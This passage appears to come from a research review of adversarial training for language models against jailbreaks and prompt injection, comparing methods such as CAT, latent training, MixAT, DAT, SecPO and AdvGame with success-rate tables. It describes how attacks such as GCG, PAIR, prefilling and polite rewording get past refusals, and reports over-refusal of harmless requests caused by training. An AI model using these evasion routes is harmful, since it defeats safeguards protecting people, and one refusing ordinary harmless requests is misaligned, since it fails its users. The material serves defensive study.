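But a less thorough search inside the ball did not visibly reduce robustness to GCG, the only attack the researchers tested. In another experiment on Gemma, they used a single large step instead of ten. GCG's success rate fell by 62.5 points, compared with 52.5 points for the ten-step version, although scores on knowledge and reasoning tests fell slightly more with the single step.

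Later tests found little or no benefit from CAT against GCG on Llama models. Xhonneux and colleagues had reported that CAT cut GCG's success rate on Llama-2 from 42.5% to 5%. In their 2026 work on information-theoretic training, Zhang and colleagues measured success rates of 32.5% on the original Llama-2, 30% on the published CAT model and 32.5% on a CAT model they trained themselves. On Llama-3-8B, their own CAT model was more vulnerable than the original, at 22.5% compared with 10%. On Mistral, however, CAT cut the rate from 87.5% to 32.5%. Differences in the 40 requests each group used, or in GCG's settings, may account for some of the disagreement.

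### A correlation from four models

If resistance to embedding attacks predicted resistance to GCG, developers could use embedding attacks, which take less compute, to measure robustness as well as to train for it. As evidence for such a link, Xhonneux and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 (p = 0.0075) between the loss under an embedding attack and the loss under GCG, across versions of Gemma trained with different values of ε.

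The correlation of 0.99 and its p-value of 0.0075 imply that only four models were compared. With four points, the standard two-sided test of a correlation r gives a p-value of exactly 1 − r, so a p-value of 0.0075 means r = 0.9925, which rounds to 0.99. With five points, the same correlation would give a p-value of about 0.001. The paper's chart of the effect of ε also shows four values of ε, from 0.0125 to 0.1.

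At least one of the four models was probably useless. According to the paper's appendix, the version with the highest GCG loss, about 14.9, scored close to zero on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing would score 25%, so it was probably not giving valid answers. A model that can no longer write sensible replies will give any particular harmful reply a low probability, whichever attack is used. One such model, far from the other three on both measures, could produce a correlation near 0.99 by itself.

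The appendix also contradicts the main text, which associates larger values of ε with more robustness and less usefulness. The appendix describes the reverse. In either case, the correlation covers only one small model and one token attack, so it is not evidence about PAIR, which CAT often failed to stop.

### Refusals that depend on wording

Xhonneux and colleagues found a more basic failure by talking to the trained models. The R2D2 model refused both "Tell me a story" and "Tell me how to build a bomb", but answered both when they began with "Could you please". HarmBench's harmful requests are mostly commands, so the model had apparently learned to refuse commands instead of harmful content.

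The R2D2 model answered only 42.5% of the 40 harmless commands, compared with 100% for the original Zephyr. The usual tests of usefulness had missed this problem because researchers often run them without the chat template, the formatting that marks a user's message, even though they test safety with it. When Xhonneux and colleagues asked the models 5,700 MMLU questions with the template, the R2D2 model refused 308, Zephyr with CAT refused 217, and the original Zephyr refused none.

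They also rewrote the 40 harmful requests politely. The table shows how often each model complied.

| Model | Original | CAT | CAPO | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 5% | 0% | 10% | |
| Phi-3-mini | 25% | 10% | 0% | |
| Mistral-7B | 42.5% | 15% | | |
| Zephyr-7B | 52.5% | 0% | | 12.5% |

Training usually reduced compliance with polite requests too. But the R2D2 model complied with five of the 40, although GCG had failed against it on every request in the same paper's tests. On Gemma, CAPO increased compliance from two requests to four, which may be due to chance. The true rates are probably higher, because the automatic judge labelled several harmful replies as safe.

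These errors come from gaps in what the attacks cover. GCG adds a suffix to a command, and the embedding attack shifts the embeddings of the command's tokens, so neither produces a polite version of the request. Searching more thoroughly around the same commands would not have changed this. Training on more varied requests could correct the errors if the data also included harmless commands for the model to answer.

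### Attacks on hidden activations

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, trained models against changes to their hidden states. They expected this to remove unwanted behaviour more thoroughly than training against changes to the input, because later layers represent text more abstractly. However, a change to a hidden state may not correspond to any text, and an attacker cannot round it to the nearest token.

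The attack adds shifts to the hidden activations at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, at the positions of the request but not the reply. Each layer has its own limit on the L2 length of the shift, and projected gradient descent adjusts the four shifts together. Earlier latent training used untargeted attacks, which were optimized only to make the desired reply less likely. This attack is also optimized to make a particular harmful reply more likely, and the model then learns to refuse under the same shifts. Untargeted training did about as well as the targeted version against some attacks and much worse against others.

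The table shows the results on Llama-3-8B. Refusal training uses the same toward and away terms without an attack. The version with latent attacks also includes an embedding attack. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the beginning of the model's reply. In a many-shot attack, the prompt contains many examples of an assistant complying.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With embedding and latent attacks |
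|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

Refusal training alone accounts for most of the improvement on every attack except PAIR. In Xhonneux and colleagues' control, by contrast, training without an attack achieved almost nothing. The difference may come from the data, since Sheshadri and colleagues selected varied harmful requests and used a language model to write the refusals, while Xhonneux and colleagues always used the same short refusal. Adding the latent and embedding attacks to training clearly helped against PAIR, which became more successful after refusal training alone.

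The embedding attack could have produced some of the gain on Llama-3, because the comparison doesn't include a version without the latent attack. On Llama-2, the researchers tested the embedding attack separately, and adding the latent attack gave the best average robustness. The combined version also matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure. It used over 700 times fewer passes but only about 36 times fewer GPU-hours, so counting passes greatly overstates the practical saving.

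The success rates in the table may be too high. Sheshadri and colleagues estimated that in some cases most of the replies their automatic judge counted as harmful were false positives. They also found prompts by hand that jailbroke the trained Llama-3 model, although this was relatively difficult.

Latent attacks may be especially useful against planted triggers, which token searches rarely recover. A suitable shift in the hidden activations could imitate a trigger's effect without anyone finding the trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues removed backdoors more effectively by adding latent attacks to preference training than by using preference training alone. The defender did not know the trigger and had only a vague description of the bad behaviour, but the method still requires some idea of what the trigger makes the model do.

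### Removing the refusal signal and correcting over-refusal

Later methods changed how the latent attack chooses its shift. In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) argue that different jailbreaks all work by removing a signal in the hidden activations that leads the model to refuse. They estimate this signal by subtracting the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. Their method, ReFAT, removes the signal during training and teaches the model to refuse anyway. This replaces the inner search with a simple calculation, but it covers only attacks that work by removing this signal.

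Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*, refined the attack by removing only the parts of the signal that vary least between pairs of requests. They also tried to correct a side effect of adversarial training, which had moved the activations for harmless requests that sound harmful towards those for harmful requests, so the model refused more of these harmless requests. Their correction runs whenever the model is used. At each layer, a simple classifier estimates whether a request is harmless but sounds harmful. If so, the method moves the activations just far enough towards those for ordinary harmless requests to bring the estimate below a threshold.

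On Llama-3-8B, the original model refused 10% of 130 requests of this kind. Targeted latent training raised the refusal rate to 44.6%, ReFAT to 29.2%, and Yi and colleagues' method to 26.2%. In a separate test of the correction in their paper, the refusal rate was 52.3% without it and 36.2% with it. The paper doesn't explain why the 36.2% differs from the 26.2%.

The correction also had large and inconsistent effects on robustness. Yi and colleagues used an attack that combines a prompt template with a random token search. On Llama-3, the attack succeeded 67.9% of the time without the correction and 13.8% with it, so most of that model's resistance came from the run-time correction rather than the adversarial training. On Mistral, the correction raised the attack's success rate from 10.7% to 26.4%.

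Even on Llama-3, the low success rate did not carry over to AdvBench, another set of harmful requests. There, the same attack succeeded 63% of the time against the corrected model, 67% against the model given targeted latent training and 76% against the original. The gap between 13.8% and 63% for the same model suggests that the attack's failures on the first set were not due to general robustness.

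### Giving more weight to the worst examples

CAT and CAPO minimise the average loss over the harmful examples, so a few severe failures can have little influence. WARDEN, the method that Zhang and colleagues proposed, instead minimises the worst average that someone could produce by reweighting the examples within a limit. The limit applies to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure from information theory of how far the new weights depart from equal ones. The solution gives each example a weight proportional to

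exp(loss / τ)

where τ controls how strongly the weights favour high losses. Suppose three examples have losses of 1, 1 and 3. With τ = 10, the worst example gets 38% of the weight, close to an equal share. With τ = 1, it gets 79%.

WARDEN reduced GCG's success rate from 32.5% with CAT to 17.5% on Mistral, and from 32.5% to between 20% and 22.5% on Llama-2. In other cases, the model gained robustness by refusing too many harmless requests. One version of WARDEN stopped every attack on Llama-3 but answered only 65% of harmless requests, compared with 100% for the researchers' own CAT model. On Zephyr, WARDEN reduced the average attack success rate from 22.6% with CAPO to 12.1%, but the share of harmless requests answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%.

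The strength of the reweighting also has to be set carefully. In a test with CAPO on Mistral, recalculating the strength at every step gave an average attack success rate of 20.6%. Keeping it fixed at one setting gave 53.6%, worse than the 44.1% for CAPO without reweighting. Even with the right strength, WARDEN can only emphasise failures that the embedding attack has already found, so it cannot add a missing type of request or a prompt outside the ball.

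### Latent attacks without a target reply

Targeted attacks are also limited to searching for one prescribed harmful reply at a time. *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead searches simultaneously for many different ways to change the model's behaviour. Its attacker learns a set of directions and adds one of them to the activations at an early layer. It measures the average change each direction causes at a later layer over a batch of harmful requests.

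The attacker puts these average changes side by side in a matrix and maximises its nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values. The norm is larger when the changes are large, similar across requests, and different for each direction. For example, two changes of length 3 have a nuclear norm of about 4.2 if they point the same way and 6 if they are at right angles. The model then learns to refuse harmful requests under every direction and to keep its original answers to harmless ones.

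The directions the attacker found produced recognisably different behaviours, including role-play, code, other languages and plain compliance, although it was given no description of what harmful replies should look like. Many written jailbreaks use the same approaches, which suggests that some of these directions correspond to effects that text can produce.

The table compares this method with targeted latent training. The attack columns give an automatic judge's average harmfulness score from 0 to 100, so they are not success rates. CodeChameleon disguises a request as a programming task. The last column is the share of harmless but suspicious requests that the model refused.

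| Model and training | GCG | TAP | CodeChameleon | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 49.9 | 34.3 | 23.3 | 5.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, targeted | 6.9 | 17.7 | 19.9 | 21.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, target-free | 1.3 | 11.6 | 6.3 | 12.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 29.8 | 21.2 | 22.3 | 10.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, targeted | 4.5 | 7.8 | 19.2 | 38.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, target-free | 2.2 | 6.3 | 8.3 | 19.5% |
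| Mistral-7B, original | 63.3 | 65.5 | 25.9 | 1.2% |
| Mistral-7B, targeted | 9.7 | 19.3 | 22.8 | 4.7% |
| Mistral-7B, target-free | 3.2 | 11.2 | 8.9 | 4.2% |

Targeted training hardly changed CodeChameleon's score, while target-free training cut it by more than 60% on all three models. TAP remained the most effective of the attacks against the Qwen and Mistral models given target-free training, much as PAIR had remained effective against CAT. Target-free training also caused fewer unnecessary refusals than targeted training. Part of that advantage may come from its training data, which included 1,000 other prompts from the benchmark used to measure these refusals.

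Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement to the variety of the directions. On Qwen, they compared training with no attack, one targeted direction, the 64 most varied directions, and all 512. Training with no attack fitted the refusal examples fastest but left the model most vulnerable. One targeted direction helped only somewhat, while the 64 varied directions worked as well as all 512. Variety and number both increased between one direction and 64, so this comparison can't separate their effects. Training with 64 similar directions would show which of the two made the difference.

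## Training experiments that compare or combine attack types

Training on embedding attacks protects a model better against added suffixes than against rewritten requests. Several research groups have therefore combined embedding attacks with text attacks, or used text attacks alone. They test models trained in different ways against the same attacks, which makes it easier to see what each part of the search contributes.

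### Embedding attacks on reworded requests

CAT, the embedding method described earlier, searches a small ball around the original harmful request. In *MixAT*, Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) move the centre of that ball. They first reword the request with PAP, a method in which a language model applies one of 40 persuasion strategies, and then run the embedding attack on the reworded version. The perturbation set is

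R(x) + B(ε)

where R(x) contains the rewordings of request x, and B(ε) contains every embedding shift of length up to ε. By default, half of the training batches start from rewordings and half from the original requests. A variant called DualAT trains on rewordings without shifts and on shifts of the original request, but never applies both to the same prompt.

The researchers sent 40 HarmBench requests to each model in seven ways: directly, inside jailbreaks written by people, and with PAP, PAIR, TAP, AutoDAN and GCG. Their main measure is the share of requests for which at least one of the seven works. This is closer to the worst case than the success rate of any one method, because a real attacker can try them all. The table shows the results for Zephyr-7B. The last column is the share of harmless requests that the model answered, out of 250 in XSTest, a test of over-refusal.

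| Training | GCG | PAIR | At least one attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 97.5% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Embedding attacks on original requests | 12.5% | 25% | 75% | 45.6% |
| Rewordings, no embedding attack | 55% | 15% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| DualAT | 10% | 15% | 22.5% | 47.2% |
| MixAT, half rewordings | 12.5% | 0% | 15% | 74.0% |
| MixAT, all rewordings | 2.5% | 0% | 12.5% | 93.6% |
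| MixAT with some GCG suffixes | 2.5% | 5% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

Training on rewordings alone left the model vulnerable to GCG and to jailbreaks written by people. Adding the embedding attack to the same rewordings cut the combined success rate from 77.5% to 12.5%, and the model answered almost as many harmless requests as before. However, training with the embedding attack on the original requests had left the model vulnerable in three quarters of cases.

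On other models, MixAT's gain in robustness came with more refusals of harmless requests. On Llama-3-8B, MixAT reduced the combined success rate from 90% to 25%, compared with 82.5% for CAT and 70% for training on rewordings alone. But the share of harmless XSTest requests that the model answered fell from 98% to 40% with MixAT. On Qwen2.5-32B, the combined success rate was 7.5% with MixAT and 100% with training on rewordings alone, and MixAT reduced the share of harmless requests answered from 98.8% to 47.2%.

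Training was also less effective when the researchers generated all the attacks in advance against the original model, rather than against the model as it changed. The combined success rate of the attacks rose from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama-3.

Some of these figures are uncertain because results vary between runs. Dékány and colleagues attacked the published CAT version of Zephyr three times with the same 40 requests, and PAIR succeeded on 42.5%, 17.5% and 5% of them. The combined rate varied from 40% to 70%. For the MixAT model it stayed between 12.5% and 17.5%, so random variation cannot explain the difference between the two methods, though it could explain some of the conflicting results for CAT in earlier studies. Over-refusal also varied. Three MixAT models trained with different random seeds answered 62.8%, 74.0% and 88.4% of the harmless requests.

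The choice of harmful requests can matter even more. Mazeika and colleagues trained the R2D2 model on GCG suffixes. PAIR succeeded against this model on 7.5% of HarmBench requests, but on 87.5% of 40 harmful requests from XSTest.

Training Zephyr on A100s took 8 GPU-hours with MixAT and 13 with CAT. CAT took longer only because it ran for 760 updates instead of 300, and each MixAT update was about 50% slower than a CAT update. Xhonneux and colleagues' timings imply just 42 minutes for CAT. If CAT takes 13 hours instead, R2D2 would need about ten times as much GPU time as CAT, rather than more than a hundred times. Including GCG suffixes in a tenth of the batches made MixAT training nearly eight times slower.

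### Prompts sampled from a diffusion model

MixAT's rewordings all come from one list of 40 strategies. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu and colleagues try to cover the range of natural requests more broadly. Their method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), uses a diffusion language model. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it can easily sample a reply to a given prompt but not a prompt for a given reply. A diffusion language model fills in missing tokens at any position, so it can do both. DAT works as follows:

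1. For each of 100 harmful replies, the diffusion model LLaDA-8B fills in 1,000 prompts that might have come before it.
2. The model to be defended answers each prompt, and a judging model scores how harmful the answer is.
3. The researchers keep the 16 most effective prompts for each reply, 1,600 in total.
4. They run CAT's embedding attack on these prompts and train the model to refuse. They set no practical limit on the size of the shifts, so only the number of steps (20 or 40) limits the attack.

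Hu and colleagues support the method with a bound. Define the risk as the average, over harmful replies and the prompts that lead to them, of the highest loss within the embedding search's permitted set. The true risk uses real prompts, and the surrogate risk uses prompts from the diffusion model. Then

|true risk − surrogate risk| ≤ 2Mη

where the loss always lies between −M and M, and η is the diffusion model's error. The error is measured by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of prompts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The proof takes one harmful reply at a time. Moving from one distribution of prompts to another can change the average of a quantity between −M and M by at most 2M times the distance between them. Averaging over the replies gives the result.

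Suppose 2% of real prompts are translations, and the diffusion model never produces any but is otherwise perfect. The error is 0.02, so the two risks differ by at most 0.04M. But an attacker can send a translation every time, and the bound would hold even if every translated request succeeded, because it limits an average over natural prompts, not the worst case.

A small η is also a very strong assumption for text. If the diffusion model had a 10% chance at each of 30 positions of choosing a token that makes the prompt unlike any real one, only 4% of its prompts would be realistic, so η would be at least 0.96. The bound would be about 1.92M, barely below the 2M that holds for any two distributions. Hu and colleagues did not measure η.

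The actual training departs from the theorem in three other ways, so the case for DAT rests on its experiments. The theorem's bound covers only the unfiltered distribution of prompts, but training keeps 16 of every 1,000 prompts, which produces a distribution at a distance of about 0.98 from the unfiltered one. The theorem also compares exact averages, whereas training uses a finite sample. Finally, the theorem requires a bounded loss, but DAT removes the cut-offs that CAT applies.

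### What DAT shows about coverage error

The table gives success rates on 100 harmful requests from the benchmark JailbreakBench. The inpainting attack tries 1,024 prompts from a diffusion model on each request. The combined column counts a request if any of these attacks succeeded, or if repeatedly sampling responses to the original request did. The XSTest scores are not comparable with those in *MixAT*, since the original Llama-3-8B scored 66% here and 98% there.

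| Model and training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | At least one | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, latent attacks | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, diffusion prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
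| Llama-3-8B, DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 92% | 45% | 98% | 99% | 100% | 74.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, CAT | 9% | 14% | 11% | 92% | 93% | 54.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MixAT with GCG | 5% | 2% | 0% | 75% | 75% | 38.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DAT | 5% | 0% | 2% | 14% | 18% | 46.4% |

Inpainting succeeded on most requests against every model trained without diffusion prompts, including models that GCG and Best-of-N rarely broke. These failures are coverage errors. The number of attempts probably doesn't fully explain them, since Best-of-N also made 1,000 attempts per request and never succeeded against CAT on Llama-3.

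DAT's advantage over MixAT depends entirely on Inpainting, an attack that generates its prompts in the same way as DAT's training data. On Llama-3, the other four attacks together broke at most 10% of requests for MixAT and 18% for DAT, and on Qwen at most 7% and 8%. These limits are the sums of the four attacks' success rates. The test used different harmful requests from those in training, so DAT did more than memorise. But Hu and colleagues did not test past-tense or translated requests, even though failures on such requests motivated the method, so it is unclear how far DAT extends beyond prompts from diffusion models.

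Two further experiments on Llama-3 show that training on more varied sampled prompts helped only if they included requests that the model had failed on. As the number of training prompts per harmful reply rose from 1 to 16, Inpainting's success rate fell from 54% to 22%, while the model answered about 40% of the harmless requests throughout. Training on the 16 least effective prompts out of 1,000 left the success rate at 61%, worse than training on one effective prompt.

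### Strong prompt injections and a new loss

In *SecPO*, Chen and colleagues applied text-based adversarial training to prompt injection. They started from Meta-SecAlign, which places untrusted data in a separate part of the chat format. Each Meta-SecAlign training example contains a user's instruction, some data, and a second instruction that a fixed template inserts at the start or end of the data. The example also includes a good reply that follows the user's instruction and a bad reply that follows the injected one. Training uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method for learning from pairs of replies.

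SecPO changes both the injections and the loss. For each example, it runs the 240-attempt version of PAIR described earlier against the current model, then trains on the highest-scoring injection, even if it failed.

The new loss has the same form as DPO's, −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)) and the margin m is

m = β · ( log [P(good given x) / P₀(good given x₀)] − log [P(bad given x) / P₀(bad given x₀)] )

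Here P is the model in training, P₀ is the undefended model and x is the input with the injection. In DPO, x₀ is the same injected input, so the loss measures the new model's progress from a model that obeys injections, but also keeps it close to that model. In SecPO, x₀ is the input without the injection, so the reference is the behaviour the developer wants, which is to answer as if the injection were absent.

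For example, suppose β is 0.1 and the undefended model's log-probability for the good reply minus that for the bad one is −40 with the injection and +80 without it. At the start of training, the margin m is 0 with DPO and −12 with SecPO. If training then raises the difference on the injected input from −40 to +10, the margins become 5 and −7. The training signal from an example is proportional to σ(−m), so it has fallen to 0.7% of its maximum with DPO but is still at 99.9% with SecPO. SecPO therefore keeps training on the examples in which the injection most changed the undefended model's preference.

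Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with the full search. To reduce compute, they trained Qwen3.6-27B on the injections saved from the Llama run. The table shows success rates on the SEP benchmark. The three adaptive attacks did not appear in training.

| Model and training | Fixed templates | Genetic search | TAP | PISmith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, fixed injections, DPO (Meta-SecAlign) | 1.8% | 89.1% | 84.6% | 95.1% |
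| Llama, PAIR injections, DPO | 2.3% | 29.2% | 31.9% | 23.5% |
| Llama, PAIR injections, SecPO loss | 1.4% | 12.3% | 12.2% | 7.0% |
| Qwen, fixed injections, DPO (Meta-SecAlign) | 2.9% | 93.7% | 90.1% | 94.0% |
| Qwen, saved injections, DPO | 5.5% | 60.9% | 46.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen, saved injections, SecPO loss | 1.8% | 13.3% | 12.5% | 1.8% |

On Llama, stronger injections reduced the success rate of genetic search by 60 percentage points, and the new loss reduced it by another 17. On Qwen, the saved injections reduced it by 33 points and the new loss by another 48. The saved injections targeted another model, which may explain why they helped less. The researchers did not run the three adaptive attacks on models trained with the new loss and fixed injections, so it is unclear how much the loss would achieve without the search.

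The injections also helped with SecOPD, a defence from the same group that uses a different training method. When the researchers replaced SecOPD's original data with the injections, genetic search's success rate on Qwen fell from 86.7% to 34.4%.

The robust models performed about as well as the originals on most tests. Average scores on six benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following went from 46.9% to 47.5% on Llama and from 88.9% to 89.1% on Qwen. On AgentDyn, where an agent must use information in untrusted data to choose its next action, Qwen completed 71.7% of 60 tasks both before and after SecPO training. This is some evidence that the model had not learned to ignore data altogether.

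Protection also extended to tasks unlike those in training. On AgentDojo, genetic search succeeded in 8.8% of 80 cases against the trained model, compared with 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign. The training data contained no images, yet an adaptive attack that writes instructions on images never succeeded within 1,600 attempts. The same attack succeeded against Meta-SecAlign in 77% to 100% of cases, depending on the attacker's goal. The injections that still worked in the agent tests often presented the attacker's task as a necessary step in the user's task.

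The training search missed some working injections. During the SecPO run on Llama, PAIR rarely found an effective injection after step 30 of about 75, but genetic search later succeeded in 12.3% of test cases. Genetic search had up to 800 attempts per case, compared with PAIR's 240, and ran on different cases, so the result does not measure PAIR's search error exactly, but it does show that a failed search during training was weak evidence of safety.

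The Llama run took 18 hours on 16 H200 GPUs, or 288 GPU-hours, plus the compute for the attacking and judging models. With about 19,000 examples, it required roughly 4.6 million attempts. Training Qwen on the saved injections took 56 GPU-hours.

### Embedding attacks against static text

In an appendix to *SecPO*, Chen and colleagues also report an experiment that replaced the text search with an embedding attack. They added ten adjustable vectors to each injection in Llama-3.1-8B's training data, placing them in random gaps in the injection, between two sentences, or at the end. The vectors started as the embeddings of common words such as "the" and "and". The attack adjusted them for five or ten steps to make the bad reply more likely, and DPO then updated the model.

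| Training attack | Success of fixed templates | MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | GSM8K (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed text, no embedding attack | 1.8% | 46.7% | 84.4% |
| Random gaps, 5 steps | 7.0% | 45.3% | 82.6% |
| Random gaps, 10 steps | 4.4% | 40.4% | 79.8% |
| Between sentences, 5 steps | 3.3% | 45.2% | 83.0% |
| Between sentences, 10 steps | 2.2% | 25.9% | 69.7% |
| End of injection, 5 steps | 4.4% | 46.7% | 83.5% |
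| End of injection, 10 steps | 2.2% | 38.9% | 80.4% |

None of the six versions beat training on fixed text. Ten steps always gave a lower attack success rate than five but also reduced the benchmark scores. Some of the apparent gain in security may therefore have come from the model getting worse at following any instruction.

These results don't necessarily contradict the success of CAT, because the two experiments measured robustness to different attacks. Xhonneux and colleagues ran GCG and PAIR against each trained model, whereas the *SecPO* appendix reports only six fixed templates, which resemble the injections in Meta-SecAlign's training data. Judged by those templates alone, training on PAIR injections would also have looked like a failure. With DPO, it raised the templates' success rate from 1.8% to 2.3% on Llama and from 2.9% to 5.5% on Qwen, even though the success rates of all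 three adaptive attacks fell sharply.

The experiments also had different baselines. CAT started from chatbots that GCG could often break, and its control without an embedding attack barely helped. In the injection experiment, training on fixed text had already reduced the templates' success rate from 98.1% to 1.8%, which left little room for improvement on that test.

The embedding attacks also differed. CAT shifts the embeddings of the harmful request's tokens, whereas Chen and colleagues inserted new vectors and left the injection's tokens unchanged. With their step size, ten steps could move each number in a vector by only about 0.005. The embedding values in the Llama-based reasoning model described earlier have a standard deviation of about 0.02, so the inserted vectors probably stayed close to the common words they started from. A model could learn to resist injections with such filler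 without becoming much better at resisting stronger ones.

The experiment therefore covers one model, one loss and one static test. It shows that this kind of embedding attack was a poor replacement for fixed text on familiar injections, but not whether it would have helped against an adaptive attacker. CAT's weak results against PAIR and Inpainting suggest that it might not help much, since prompt injections found by genetic search or TAP are also rewritten text. Running genetic search on the six models would test this directly. *MixAT* suggests another experiment, applying the embedding attack to PAIR's injections instead of to weak ones.

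### Robustness transfer in text-scoring models

Disputes over what counts as a harmful reply complicate comparisons between chatbots. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) avoids this problem by studying models that output a score. Retrievers and rerankers score how relevant a passage is to a search query, and reward models score a chatbot's replies during its training. An attack on an irrelevant passage or a bad reply succeeds if it makes that text outscore the right one, so no judge is needed to decide whether the attack worked.

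The researchers trained such models against simple spelling and word changes, gradient-guided token swaps (HotFlip, a forerunner of GCG), one-step embedding attacks, inserted text, or paraphrases. They also trained a version against all of these except paraphrases. The test attacks that edited text could try 256 candidates in each of up to 512 rounds.

Adversarial training mostly protected models against the type of attack used in training. For reward models, HotFlip's success rate was 95.3% without adversarial training, 92.7% after training on embedding attacks and 68.3% after training on HotFlip swaps. For rerankers without adversarial training, inserting an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage raised the passage's score 21.1% of the time. That rate was 20.1% after training on embedding attacks, 21.8% after training on HotFlip swaps and 0.2% after training on inserted text. Training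 on paraphrases gave little protection, which is consistent with the finding in the DAT experiments that varied text is useful only if it includes inputs on which the model fails.

Combined training usually produced the most robust models. After it, HotFlip succeeded against reward models 64.7% of the time, and inserted sentences succeeded against rerankers 0.3% of the time. Specialised training was sometimes better, as with rerankers, where HotFlip succeeded 88.3% of the time after training on HotFlip alone and 94.5% after combined training. Swaps proposed by another language model still succeeded against at least 90% of the texts in every case.

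These defences had little effect on usefulness. Average accuracy changed from 63.3% to 62.9% for reward models with combined training, and ranking quality rose slightly for retrievers and rerankers. Tamber and colleagues then used the reward models to train chatbots, which tests a reward model continually because the chatbot learns whatever scores well. In one comparison, a judging model preferred the chatbot trained with the more robust reward model 46.1% of the time and the other chatbot 39.9%. The results come from small models, with at most 3 billion parameters in the attack tests, and a chatbot has no equivalent of a correct ranking to train on. They still support the pattern in *MixAT*, where training on each kind of attack left weaknesses that training on another could address.

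### Attackers and defenders trained together

PAIR, PAP and diffusion sampling all use a fixed model to write the attacks. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) instead trains an attacker and a defender at the same time, as OpenAI later did at larger scale for GPT-Red. In each step of its method, AdvGame, the attacker rewrites a request in two ways and the defender writes two replies to each version. A judging model picks the better replies and the more successful rewriting, and the attacker and defender learn from these choices. The judge also rejects rewritings that change the meaning of the request.

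AdvGame rewards the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful request or avoids answering a harmless one, so the search covers both harmful replies and over-refusal. If the attacker were rewarded for any bad response, it could win by provoking gibberish, which is neither safe nor helpful.

The table shows success rates on HarmBench. Self-RedTeam is an earlier method in which one model plays both roles with opposite rewards.

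| Model and training | PAIR | TAP | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Self-RedTeam | 37.2% | 40.3% | 23.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AdvGame | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 42.5% | 49.0% | 42.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Self-RedTeam | 23.7% | 34.5% | 25.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvGame | 9.1% | 12.8% | 24.4% |

In contrast to CAT, AdvGame resisted rewritten requests well but was no better than Self-RedTeam against GCG. A penalty in training keeps the attacker close to ordinary language, so it rarely produces strings like GCG's. Paulus and colleagues chose this restriction, reasoning that a filter can catch improbable text, although other researchers have found suffixes that get past such a filter.

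Usefulness was stable or better on most tests, but over-refusal results were mixed. On Llama, the share of harmless requests answered rose from 84.4% to 88.0% on XSTest but fell from 98.8% to 69.9% on the harmless requests in WildJailbreak. On Qwen, the share fell by only 1.2 points on XSTest and 5.6 points on WildJailbreak.

Training the attacker mattered less than two other design choices. In tests on Qwen, when the attacker learned only to produce the right format, HarmBench's stored attacks succeeded 5.1% of the time, compared with 4.7% under the full method, and WildJailbreak's succeeded 16.6% of the time, compared with 8.5%. WildJailbreak's rate rose to 30.8% when the judge scored replies one at a time instead of comparing them, and to 49.5% when the training text came from the latest models rather than from running averages of their recent versions. All of these tests used prompts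 fixed in advance, so they may understate how much training the attacker helps against someone who adapts to the model.

Another 2026 method, MAGIC, also trains an attacker and a defender together. Chen and colleagues cite the amount of computation it needs as a reason to use PAIR for SecPO. AdvGame's runs took at most 768 GPU-hours (48 hours on 16 H200s), less than three times as many as SecPO's run on a model of the same size.

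## Attacks on trained models by outside researchers

Most published success rates for attacks on trained models come from the researchers who trained the models. Other researchers who later attacked the same models usually succeeded far more often.

### Why developers overrate their own defences

Developers often test a defence only with static attacks. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) notes that defences with strong results on such tests have failed once attackers could adapt. Developers who do run a search tend to choose a standard one, keep settings that its inventors tuned on other models, and stop after a modest number of steps. Small mistakes can then make a defence look robust, as the mismatched prompt template did for SecAlign. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*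 (2026) still leaves to future work both larger attack budgets and attacks that exploit knowledge of the defence, such as which token positions it protects.

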